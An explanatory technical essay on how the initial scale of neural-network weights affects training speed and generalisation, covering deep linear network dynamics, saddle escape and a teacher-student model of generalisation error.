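# Small or large initial weights in deep networks: does fast training conflict with good generalisation?

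## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer gives it examples and runs an algorithm that changes the weights until the outputs are right. The weights need starting values, which programmers usually draw at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, called the initialisation scale, is the typical size of a weight before training.

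According to theory, deep networks should start with large weights because they learn slowly from very small ones. But when training data is limited, large initial weights make large networks predict badly on new cases, which is a reason to start with small weights instead. Advani and Saxe (2017) discussed both recommendations in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* and left open whether they conflict in very deep networks.

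### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many different weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last might hold a score for each possible label. One weighted sum with its nonlinearity is a unit. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. The nonlinearity that matters most here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers as they are. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

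$$h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1}),$$

where $W_l$ is the layer's table of weights and $\phi$ the nonlinearity. Without $\phi$ the network is linear, and its $D$ layers multiply out to a single matrix, $W^{\text{tot}} = W_D \cdots W_1$. Linear networks are too simple for most real tasks, but theorists can often solve their training exactly, and stacking the layers already makes that training behave in nonlinear ways.

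Training needs a measure of failure. In most of the theory this is the mean squared error over the $P$ training examples,

$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} (y^\mu - \hat{y}^\mu)^2,$$

with $y$ the right answer and $\hat{y}$ the network's. Gradient descent computes the slope of this error with respect to each weight and moves every weight a short way downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, over and over. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the everyday version, estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

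Low training error is a means to low generalisation error, which is the error on new examples from the same source. People estimate generalisation error on a test set that they keep out of training. It can be high even when training error is low if the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples. VGG, an image classifier that Advani and Saxe use as an example, has 155 million weights and was trained on the 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. In a network this large, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Which of these settings gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights, so they can affect the test error even after the training error has reached zero.

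### Why the weights start at random, and how large

Gradient descent cannot train a deep network whose weights all start at zero. The smallest deep network has two weights in a chain, $\hat{y} = w_2 w_1 x$. The slope of the squared error is $-2(y-\hat{y})\,w_2 x$ with respect to $w_1$ and $-2(y-\hat{y})\,w_1 x$ with respect to $w_2$. If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and the weights never change. A single-layer network does not have this problem. Advani and Saxe find that zero is the best start in the shallow models they solve, but note that it would freeze learning in deep networks.

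Giving every weight the same nonzero value fails for another reason. All the units in a layer then compute the same thing, receive the same gradients and take the same steps, so a layer of 256 units behaves like a layer of one throughout training. Random initial weights prevent this by making the units differ from the start. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports a small check on 16 hidden units, in which the gradients of different units differ by 0.00 with constant weights and by up to about 0.2 with random weights.

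That leaves the size. Consider a unit that adds up $n$ inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with independent random weights of mean zero. The cross terms average out, and

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

A linear layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, where $n$ is the width of the layer below. Keeping the signal the same size from layer to layer therefore requires $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1/n$, a rule that comes from earlier work by Glorot and Bengio. A ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric signal to zero, which halves the mean square. The factor per layer becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, so the weights need twice the variance, $2/n$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this ReLU rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Gradients travel back through the same weights, so the same calculation applies to them, with the number of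 outputs in place of the number of inputs. Where the two numbers differ, Glorot and Bengio compromise on $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, while He and colleagues show that in ordinary designs either condition alone is good enough.

Precision matters because if each layer rescales the signal by $\beta$, then $L$ layers rescale it by $\beta^L$. In the textbook chapter's example of ReLU layers 256 units wide, the $2/n$ rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.088. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a popular fixed choice in early image networks, each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradient by 0.0128, so nine layers shrink it by a factor of about $10^{17}$. With a standard deviation of 1, nine layers increase it by a factor of about $10^{19}$, and a single training step makes the numbers overflow.

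The chapter also trains such networks, with ten hidden layers, to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes. After ten epochs, the network that started at 0.01 had 10% accuracy, no better than chance. Glorot and Bengio's rule gave 81 to 85% across four software libraries, and the $2/n$ rule gave 85 to 87%. A network with only one hidden layer, also started at 0.01, learned slowly in the first epoch but still reached 87%.

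He and colleagues saw something similar in larger image networks. By their formula, the linear rule weakens the signal in a ReLU network by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer, or roughly 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30. The 22-layer network trained under either rule, though it started learning earlier under theirs. The 30-layer network stalled completely under the linear rule but trained under theirs. These calculations describe the network only before its first training step, and the rules do not keep the factors near one once the weights change.

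### The wording of the open question

Advani and Saxe's evidence for small weights comes mostly from shallow networks. They analysed deep linear networks with a single output, but their nonlinear networks had at most one hidden layer. Some of these had as many as 34,430 hidden units for about 300 training examples. In the last paragraph of their discussion, they leave open how the findings carry over to deeper nonlinear networks and whether, in very deep ones, the small weights needed for good generalisation conflict with the large weights needed for fast training. Their source for the claim about speed is Saxe's earlier work with McClelland and Ganguli on deep linear networks.

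The problem already comes up in the middle of the paper, where the section on deep linear networks ends with a remark about "a potential tension between training speed and generalization performance". Small initial weights start the network near the point where all weights are zero, where gradients are tiny and training is slow. Large initial weights can remain permanently in the frozen subspace, the directions in weight space that no training example affects.

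Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) published the journal version under the same title in December, and it repeats the open question word for word. Their remark about the tension changed a little. It now says that depth introduces the tension, that small weights "dramatically slow learning in deep networks", and that large weights "can harm generalization", whereas the preprint said that large weights remain indefinitely. A new closing passage discusses work on "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features stay nearly fixed, and "active" training, in which they change to suit the task. Advani and colleagues connect relatively large initial weights with lazy training and report that active training often performs better. This is another reason to want small weights, though their own calculations do not cover it.

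Both versions suggest that the tension may explain an observation in ordinary nonlinear networks, and both cite *All you need is a good init* (Mishkin and Matas, 2015) for it. Mishkin and Matas proposed setting initial weights by measurement. They fill each layer with a random orthonormal matrix (one whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of length one), run a batch of data through the network, and rescale the layers one after another until each has an output variance of one. When they tried this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the initial period in which the error barely falls shrank from 0.5 epochs to 0.05. But the network with standard initial weights overtook theirs at the thirtieth epoch, and theirs finished 1.3% lower in accuracy. They wrote that they had "no explanation for this empirical phenomenon".

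The CaffeNet result is thin support for a conflict. In the same section, Mishkin and Matas report that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, learned faster with their method and was more accurate throughout, ending at 0.680 against 0.672. On smaller images, a 17-layer network also generally learned faster and was more accurate, except with tanh units. The two CaffeNet starts also differed in more than scale. The standard one used independent random weights with a fixed standard deviation and set some of the constant terms to one, whereas the new one used orthonormal matrices and a separate scale for each layer. Any of these differences could have caused the loss of accuracy. He and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, since their two rules differ mainly in scale. On a 14-layer ImageNet network, the error was 33.90% under the linear rule and 33.82% under theirs, and they saw no clear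 advantage in accuracy for either. None of these experiments was designed to test for a conflict, and only the CaffeNet result looks like one.

### Three things people call "scale"

Part of the difficulty is that "small weights" can mean different things in a deep network. In Advani and Saxe's shallow model it has only one meaning, because the network is a single row of weights and each input has length one. If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, so do the output on a given input and the strength with which the network passes on any one pattern. With several layers, these quantities are no longer equal.

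The size of each weight is the easiest measure to read off, but probably the least informative. The $2/n$ rule gives weights of about 0.088 in a layer with 256 inputs and 0.022 in one with 4,096, but both layers pass the signal on equally strongly.

End-to-end strength measures how strongly an untrained network passes a given input pattern through to its output. In a linear network it is the product of the layers' strengths. A chain of two weights, 10 and 0.01, has strength 0.1, and so does a chain with two weights of about 0.316. In a deep network, end-to-end strength is extremely sensitive to the strength of each layer. If every layer passes on 90% of the signal, ten layers pass on 35% and a hundred layers 0.003%. The term "standard initialisation" is also ambiguous. According to the textbook chapter, common software defaults include variances of $1/n$ and $1/(3n)$ as well as Glorot and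 Bengio's rule. Weights with variance $2/n$ are typically about 2.4 times as large as weights with variance $1/(3n)$, which over ten ReLU layers becomes a factor of nearly 7,800 in end-to-end strength.

The size of the initial output depends on the input as well as the network. He and colleagues point out that raw pixel values between −128 and 128 can produce outputs large enough to overflow, even in a network that preserves the signal perfectly. To prevent this, they made the weights of the last three layers smaller than the rule prescribes, which also lowers the end-to-end strength. One can instead change the output without changing any weights, by multiplying it by a constant or subtracting the output the network produced before training. After the subtraction, the output starts at exactly zero on every input, but its slope with respect to each weight is unchanged.

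Fast training and good generalisation seem to depend on different quantities on this list. A deep linear network starts learning slowly because the product of its layers is small. In the shallow model, large initial weights harm generalisation by adding to the output on new inputs, and subtracting the initial output would remove that harm entirely. It is much less clear whether such a simple fix works in a deep nonlinear network, because the initial weights there also influence which features the network learns.

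### Conflict or artefact

One way to test for a conflict is to fix a task and an amount of data, then vary everything else: the initial scale, the architecture, the parametrisation (how the network's function depends on its weights), the optimiser and the learning rate. The conflict is real if every combination that brings the training error near zero in few steps has clearly worse test error than the slow ones reach. If some change of architecture, parametrisation or training recipe gives both fast training and good generalisation, the conflict came from the earlier choices.

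Showing that the conflict is an artefact takes less evidence than showing that it is real. One network that trains fast and generalises as well as the slow ones is enough to show an artefact, at least for that task. Nobody can try every network, so a claim of real conflict applies only to some family of models, and it is most convincing when there is a proof. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) gives such a case for a simple model in which each input's coefficient is a product of trainable weights. Late in training, the error falls as $e^{-2\gamma t}$, where the rate $\gamma$ rises with the initial scale, but smaller scales generalise better when only a few inputs matter. The trade-off is therefore real for that model and its training rule, but the result does not settle whether it holds under a different training rule or in deep nonlinear networks.

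If an experiment uses the same learning rate for every initial scale, a slow run may only show that the rate was wrong for that scale. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) compares image networks of different depths at a single learning rate of 0.001. With SGD and batches of 128, the 56-layer and 110-layer networks failed to fit the training data when the initial weights were large, while a 9-layer network kept its training accuracy above 99%. Large initial weights were therefore not the fast choice for the deep networks at that learning rate. A fair test of speed would tune the rate separately for each scale. It is also better to compare test error when networks have reached equal training error, or each at its own best stopping point, because after a fixed number of epochs a slow network may have high test error only because it has not finished learning.

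It also helps to check that changing the initial weights changed the scale of the signals inside the network. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of small initial weights shrinks in larger models, and attributes this partly to constants in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals and can mask the intended difference. If two such models end up equally accurate, the reason may be that their signals hardly differed to begin with.

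## Why small initial weights slow a deep network down

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated how long a deep linear network takes to learn from given starting weights. Advani and Saxe base their claim about speed on this calculation. It requires little more than calculus and shows which kind of "small" causes the delay.

### Two layers

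A linear network with two weight matrices computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. If the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which people often arrange by preprocessing the data, training depends on the data only through the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated.

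Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights that give each mode its own path through the hidden layer, so that the modes do not interfere. Two numbers then describe how far the network has learned a mode. The first matrix passes the input pattern to the hidden layer with strength $a$, and the second passes it on to the output pattern with strength $b$. If the steps are small, gradient descent becomes a pair of differential equations,

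$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $t$ counts steps and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Learning is complete when $ab = s$. Each number changes at a speed proportional to the other one, so if both are tiny, neither can grow quickly.

The product $u = ab$ is the mode's end-to-end strength. By the product rule, $\tau\,du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If the two layers start equally strong, this becomes

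$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the strength at the start. This is the S-shaped logistic curve that also describes a population growing towards a limit. For a long time almost nothing seems to happen, because $u$ is growing exponentially from a very small value. Then the network learns the mode quickly, and the curve levels off at $s$. The time to half learning is

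$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0} \approx \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}.$$

With $\tau = s = 1$ and $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, learning takes about 7 time units. Making $u_0$ a thousand times smaller adds only 3.5 more, so small weights slow a two-layer network only mildly. Weak modes take longer to learn: with $s = 0.1$ and the same $u_0$, learning takes about 58 units.

The special starting weights matter little here. When Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network from small random weights, it followed the predicted curves closely enough for the formula to be useful. A network with tanh units also did so on the same task, although they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

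*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that if the hidden layer is wide enough, the error falls exponentially from a random start, at a guaranteed rate proportional to the variance of the initial weights. This guarantee is pessimistic for small weights, because in the exact solution above the initial strength affects only the length of the wait, not the late rate of learning.

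### The saddle point at zero

The quantity $a^2 - b^2$ is conserved during training, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ both change at the rate $2ab(s-ab)/\tau$. Each training run therefore follows a hyperbola in the plane of $a$ and $b$ until it meets the curve $ab = s$.

The point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle point, where the slope of the error is zero but the error falls in some directions and rises in others. Near it, the equations reduce to $\tau\,da/dt = sb$ and $\tau\,db/dt = sa$. The weights move away from zero exponentially along the line $a = b$, but converge to the saddle point along the line $a = -b$. Random initial weights almost never lie exactly on the second line, but small ones are always close to the saddle point, where the gradients are weak.

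The long delay occurs only when both layers are weak; a small end-to-end strength is not enough to cause it. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 10^{-6}$, so $u_0$ is again $10^{-6}$. Because $a$ is large, $b$ grows at full speed from the first step, and the network reaches half learning after about 0.6 time units instead of 7.

### More than two layers

In a network with $D$ weight matrices, a mode has $D$ strengths $a_1, \dots, a_D$, and $u$ is their product. The error's slope with respect to any one of them contains the product of all the others, $u/a_i$. If all the strengths start at the same value $a_0$, they stay equal, and adding up their contributions gives

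$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{u}{a_i}\right)^2 (s-u) = D\,u^{2-2/D}(s-u).$$

With $D = 2$, the power of $u$ is one, which gives exponential growth. With more matrices the power is greater than one, so that a small $u$ grows slowly even relative to its own size. While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, one can replace $s-u$ by $s$ and integrate. The wait is then

$$t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0} \;\;(D=2), \qquad t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau\,u_0^{-(1-2/D)}}{s\,(D-2)} \;\;(D>2).$$

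With more than two matrices, the learning time grows as a power of $1/u_0$ rather than as its logarithm. For $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, four matrices need about 500 time units to reach half learning, while two need 7. The table gives the half-learning times for other cases, with $\tau = s = 1$ and equally strong layers.

| Weight matrices | $u_0 = 10^{-2}$ | $u_0 = 10^{-4}$ | $u_0 = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
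| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 21 | 99 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 198 | 7,900 |

Each column keeps the end-to-end strength fixed while the depth changes. In practice, people fix the size of the weights in each layer, and the end-to-end strength $a_0^D$ then shrinks as they add layers. Putting $u_0 = a_0^D$ into the formula gives

$$t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{\tau\,a_0^{-(D-2)}}{s\,(D-2)},$$

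which grows exponentially with depth whenever $a_0$ is below one. Layers that pass on 90% of the signal look harmless, and with 50 of them the wait is only about 3 time units. With 100 it is about 310, and with 200 nearly 6 million.

These figures assume the same learning rate at every depth, so they understate how much slower the deep networks are. Near the solution, the curvature of the error is $D\,s^{2-2/D}/\tau$, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/D$. The wait, counted in steps, therefore grows as $a_0^{-(D-2)}$, without the division by $D-2$.

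Saxe and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same equation, that very deep networks "incur only a finite delay relative to shallow networks". If $u_0$ stays fixed while the depth goes to infinity, and the learning rate falls as it must, the learning time approaches a finite limit. But the delay is proportional to $s/u_0$, so it can still be very long. For $s = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.1$, their formulas give half-learning times of 2.2 for two matrices and about 10 in the infinitely deep limit, in units that allow for the lower learning rate. For $u_0 = 0.001$, the two times are 6.9 and about 1,000. They also concluded that large initial mode strengths are crucial for fast deep learning.

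"Large" here means an end-to-end strength of about one, which wide layers can reach even with tiny individual weights. Going far above one does not help, because the high curvature at the start forces a much lower learning rate. With ten matrices, a target of 1 and a starting strength of 10, the curvature at the start is more than a hundred times the curvature at the solution.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

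Saxe and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, using 50,000 of them for training. They trained linear networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers. They counted the input as a layer, so the networks had 2 to 99 weight matrices. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units. For each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps.

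With non-interfering modes and $u_0 = 0.001$ at every depth, learning time rose with depth and then levelled off. The best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to depth, as the curvature calculation predicts. Linear networks classify digits poorly, so the experiment provides evidence about fitting speed but little about accuracy.

They then compared three practical ways to choose the starting weights:

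- Independent random weights, with the variance of $1/n$ that preserves the average size of the signal. The learning time grew with depth.
- Pretraining, in which one first trains the layers to reproduce their own inputs and then trains the whole network on the real task. The learning time did not grow with depth.
- Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it. The learning times were indistinguishable from those with pretraining.

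Pretraining works here because learning to copy the input brings the end-to-end strength close to one. Pretraining also requires the main patterns of variation in the images to match the input patterns of the task's modes, and Saxe and colleagues checked that this roughly holds for MNIST. In a separate run, a five-layer network learned faster with pretraining than with small random weights (standard deviation 0.01), even counting the pretraining time.

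The scale of the initial weights does not alone determine how fast a deep network trains, even a linear one. In a square layer of a given width, independent and orthogonal weights have entries of the same typical size, and both preserve the length of an average signal. Yet training slows with depth only when the initial weights are independent. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth in large applications at the time, and grew in deeper networks.

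### Dynamical isometry

A chain of single weights shows the problem with independent weights. If each weight comes from a bell curve with variance one, the mean square of the signal stays the same from layer to layer, as it should under the $1/n$ rule. But the mean absolute value of such a weight is only about 0.8, so after fifty layers the mean absolute value of the product is about 0.00001. Very rare, extremely large products keep the mean square at one, while a typical chain shrinks the signal almost to zero.

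Something similar happens across different directions within a single wide network. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals along particular perpendicular directions. Saxe and colleagues multiplied random matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. As they multiplied more matrices together, most of the product's singular values fell towards zero while a few became very large. Signals keep their length on average only because the network greatly amplifies a few directions.

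A mode that depends on one of the weakened directions starts with a tiny $u_0$, so the network takes a long time to learn it. The amplified directions make the error surface steep, which limits the learning rate. Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because all their singular values are one, and a product of orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal.

Saxe and colleagues describe a desirable property called dynamical isometry, which a network has if the map that carries error signals back through all the layers preserves lengths, up to one overall factor of moderate size, in as many directions as possible. An average strength of one is necessary for this but not sufficient. The property can also hold in nonlinear networks. In simulated tanh networks with 100 layers, orthogonal weights kept a substantial share of the map's singular values in a moderate range when the gain was one, at the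 boundary between fading and chaotic signals.

### Proofs of exponential training time

The waiting-time formula describes carefully prepared starts and infinitely small steps. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied random starts and ordinary gradient descent in chains with one weight per layer. He proved that with standard random weights of variance one, the number of steps needed grows at least exponentially with the depth, except with exponentially small probability. Raising the learning rate does not help, since the theorem covers even rates that grow exponentially with depth. The reason is again that the product of most of the weights is exponentially small, so every gradient is too. Shamir also showed that a number of steps roughly exponential in the depth is enough under some further conditions on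 the start.

In the paper, chains whose weights all start close to one can also train slowly, even though their end-to-end strength is about one. If the product of the weights has to reach $-1$, gradient descent lowers all the weights together, the product shrinks towards zero, and the chain stays near the saddle point for an exponentially long time. Eventually one weight becomes negative, the others grow again, and training finishes. If the weights start at exactly $+1$ or $-1$, which is what orthogonal initialisation means for a single unit, gradient descent may never reach a target whose sign is opposite to that of the initial product. So besides being large enough, the initial weights must be able to reach the target without passing close to zero.

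Wider networks can usually avoid this obstacle. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices to equal minus the identity matrix, which flips the sign of every input. The number of training steps still appeared to grow exponentially with depth, both with standard random initial weights and with initial weights very close to the identity. The exponential growth disappeared when Shamir made the random deviations from the identity larger. Experiments with other targets suggested that such extremely slow training is not particularly common.

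*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that a deep linear network with independent Gaussian weights needs a width nearly proportional to its depth to train quickly. Each layer multiplies the typical signal by at most about $1 - 0.1/n$, where $n$ is the width. This small loss compounds over $L$ layers to a factor of roughly $e^{-0.1L/n}$. If the width grows more slowly than the depth, by even a small power, the error stays close to its initial value for a number of steps that is exponential in a power of the depth. Du and Hu had already shown that a width proportional to the depth is sufficient, so the requirement is nearly exact.

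For orthogonal weights, Hu and colleagues proved that the necessary width does not depend on depth. With a suitable learning rate, the error then falls by about the same factor per step as in linear regression, which has a single layer. They also trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths up to 700. The minimum width at which networks trained successfully grew in proportion to depth for Gaussian weights but stayed roughly constant for orthogonal weights.

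These theorems are less worrying in practice than the word "exponential" suggests, because the theorem on Gaussian weights rules out efficient training only for networks that are narrow compared with their depth, and most practical networks are much wider than they are deep. However, extra width does not remove the delay caused by starting with small weights in every layer if the strength of each layer stays below one.

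### From saddle to saddle

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied ordinary random weights multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ that shrinks towards zero. Unlike the earlier calculation, their analysis does not assume that the modes don't interfere, and it covers many error measures besides the squared error. The time to leave the saddle point at zero grows as $\ln(1/\alpha)$ with two matrices and as $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L > 2$ matrices. This is the same law as before, with $\alpha$ in place of the strength per layer.

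As the network leaves the first saddle point, it moves as if every layer were one unit wide, so it learns only one mode, the strongest. It then comes close to a second saddle point, where the end-to-end matrix has rank one and can produce only one output pattern. Jacot and colleagues proved that this first step happens with certainty for up to three matrices and with probability at least one half for more. They conjecture that training continues in the same way, passing near one saddle after another and raising the rank each time. In plots of the training error, the periods near saddles appear as plateaus with steep drops between them.

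This behaviour can help generalisation. In one experiment, Jacot and colleagues trained a linear network to reconstruct a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. From small weights, the network found a low-rank solution and the test error approached zero. From large weights, training was fast, but the final matrix had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for all of them. The task favours small initial weights because the hidden matrix is simple. Jacot and colleagues also write that, at the small end of the range, the bias towards low rank comes "at the cost of an asymptotically infinite training time".

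### Nonlinear networks and the number of small layers

Until recently, there was little theory on how long deep nonlinear networks stay near the first saddle. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) derived this waiting time for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Near zero these functions are almost straight lines, so the network behaves much like a linear one until it escapes. The hard part was proving that small deviations from linearity do not accumulate during the long wait. In a linear network, the conserved quantity $a^2 - b^2$ keeps the layers in balance, and Rawal and DeWeese showed that an approximate version of this conservation law holds for long enough in a nonlinear network.

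Their result also corrects the idea that depth itself sets the delay. Suppose that the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers at a normal one. The waiting time is then

$$t_{\text{wait}} \propto \frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases} 1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3,\end{cases}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures the correlation between inputs and targets. The total number of layers changes only the constant in front. In a linear chain of four weights with an end-to-end strength of $10^{-6}$, the wait is about 500 time units if all four weights are equally small. It is about 100 if three weights are 0.01 and the fourth is 1, about 7 if two are 0.001, and less than 1 if a single weight carries all the smallness.

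A deep network can therefore start with a tiny output and still train quickly if only one layer has small weights. This start may not bring the better generalisation that Advani and Saxe found for small weights, because the other layers' weights are not small.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each number of small layers from two to five, they fitted one constant at a single initial scale on MNIST. With that constant, the formula closely predicted the waiting times at the other scales and on CIFAR-10. The theory covers only the first escape in networks with a single output. It does not apply to ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies these networks and finds that their first escape is also biased towards low rank.

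Once a network has left the saddle, depth can help it learn faster. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same waiting times for random starts and then followed the error after the escape. In their model, the data vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a task is difficult if much of the answer depends on the directions with little variation. The error falls as a power of time, which is steeper for deeper networks on difficult tasks but the same at every depth on easy ones.

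The factor $u^{2-2/D}$ in the equation of Saxe and colleagues helps to explain both the initial delay and the later gain in speed. All the directions share the same layers, so growth along one speeds up learning along the others. At the start the shared strength is tiny, and learning is slow in every direction. On a difficult task the shared strength keeps growing for most of training, and deeper networks gain more speed from that growth. Watanabe and colleagues saw similar effects of depth in ReLU networks and on a task built from real images. However, they measure time only from the escape onwards, which leaves out the long wait that a deep network with small weights in every layer goes through before it benefits.

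## How large initial weights leave errors that training never removes

The waiting times above measure only how fast a network fits its training examples. To find out how initial weights affect predictions on new inputs, Advani and Saxe started with a network with no hidden layer, whose error they could calculate exactly.

### A student that learns from a noisy teacher

In their model, a "teacher" with fixed random weights generates the training data and a "student" learns from them. Each is a single row of $N$ weights:

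$$y = \bar w x + \epsilon, \qquad \hat y = w x.$$

The teacher's weights have variance $\bar\sigma^2$, the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, and the student's initial weights have variance $\sigma_0^2$. The input components are random with variance $1/N$, so a typical input has length one. With small steps, gradient descent on $P$ examples becomes

$$\tau\frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(y^\mu - w x^\mu)\,x^{\mu}.$$

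Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so training never changes the weights along a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

Suppose the teacher's weights are $(2, 0)$ and the only training input is $(1, 1)$, so the right output is 2. Each training step changes both of the student's weights by the same amount, until their sum is 2. A student that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, and one that starts at $(3, -3)$ ends at $(4, -2)$. Both fit the training example perfectly, but on the new input $(1, -1)$, where the right output is 2, the first student gives 0 and the second gives 6. The output on this input is the difference between the two weights, which training left at 6 for the second student even though it changed both weights.

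With more weights, the frozen combinations are harder to spot. Advani and Saxe find them by rotating the weight space to the principal directions of the training inputs. Let $\lambda_i$ be the summed squared length of the inputs along direction $i$, and let $z_i$ and $\bar z_i$ be the student's and the teacher's weights along it. The equations then separate:

$$\tau\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \lambda_i(\bar z_i - z_i) + \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\tilde\epsilon_i,$$

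where $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is the noise in that direction. If $\lambda_i = 0$, the right-hand side is zero and $z_i$ keeps its initial value forever. These directions form the frozen subspace. In every other direction, $z_i$ approaches $\bar z_i + \tilde\epsilon_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ exponentially, at the rate $\lambda_i/\tau$.

Averaging over teachers, noise and initial weights gives the generalisation error at time $t$:

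$$E(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2)\,e^{-2\lambda_i t/\tau} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau}\right)^2\right] + \sigma_\epsilon^2.$$

The first term is the error from what the student has not yet learned, and the second is the error from the noise it has fitted. Training does not change the weights in a frozen direction, so the first term never shrinks there and the second stays at zero.

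The rates $\lambda_i/\tau$ do not depend on the initial weights. Small initial weights therefore do not slow training in this model, so speed and generalisation can conflict only in a network with at least one more layer.

### Too little data, just enough, and plenty

The error depends mainly on $\alpha = P/N$, the number of examples per weight. Since $P$ examples can span at most $P$ directions, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all directions is frozen when $\alpha$ is below one. Without noise, a student trained to the end has the error

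$$E = (\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2)(1-\alpha).$$

The part with $\bar\sigma^2$ arises because the examples contain no information about the teacher's weights in the frozen directions. The part with $\sigma_0^2$ comes from the student's own initial weights, which add a random amount to its output on new inputs.

With half as many examples as weights, a teacher variance of 1 and no noise, the error is 0.5 if the student starts at zero, 1.0 if its initial variance is 1, and 2.5 if its initial variance is 4. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so the student with initial variance 1 predicts no better, despite fitting every training example perfectly, and the one with initial variance 4 predicts much worse. The table also covers two other amounts of data.

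| Initial variance | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For a small amount of noise, Advani and Saxe give the error of a student whose training is regularised as well as possible:

$$E \approx \begin{cases} (\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2)(1-\alpha) + \sigma_\epsilon^2 & \alpha<1\\[2pt] \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2} + \sigma_\epsilon^2 & \alpha=1\\[2pt] \sigma_\epsilon^2\,\dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

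If we subtract the initial weights from both teacher and student, the student starts at zero and the teacher has variance $\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2$. Starting with large weights is therefore equivalent to starting at zero and learning a teacher with larger weights.

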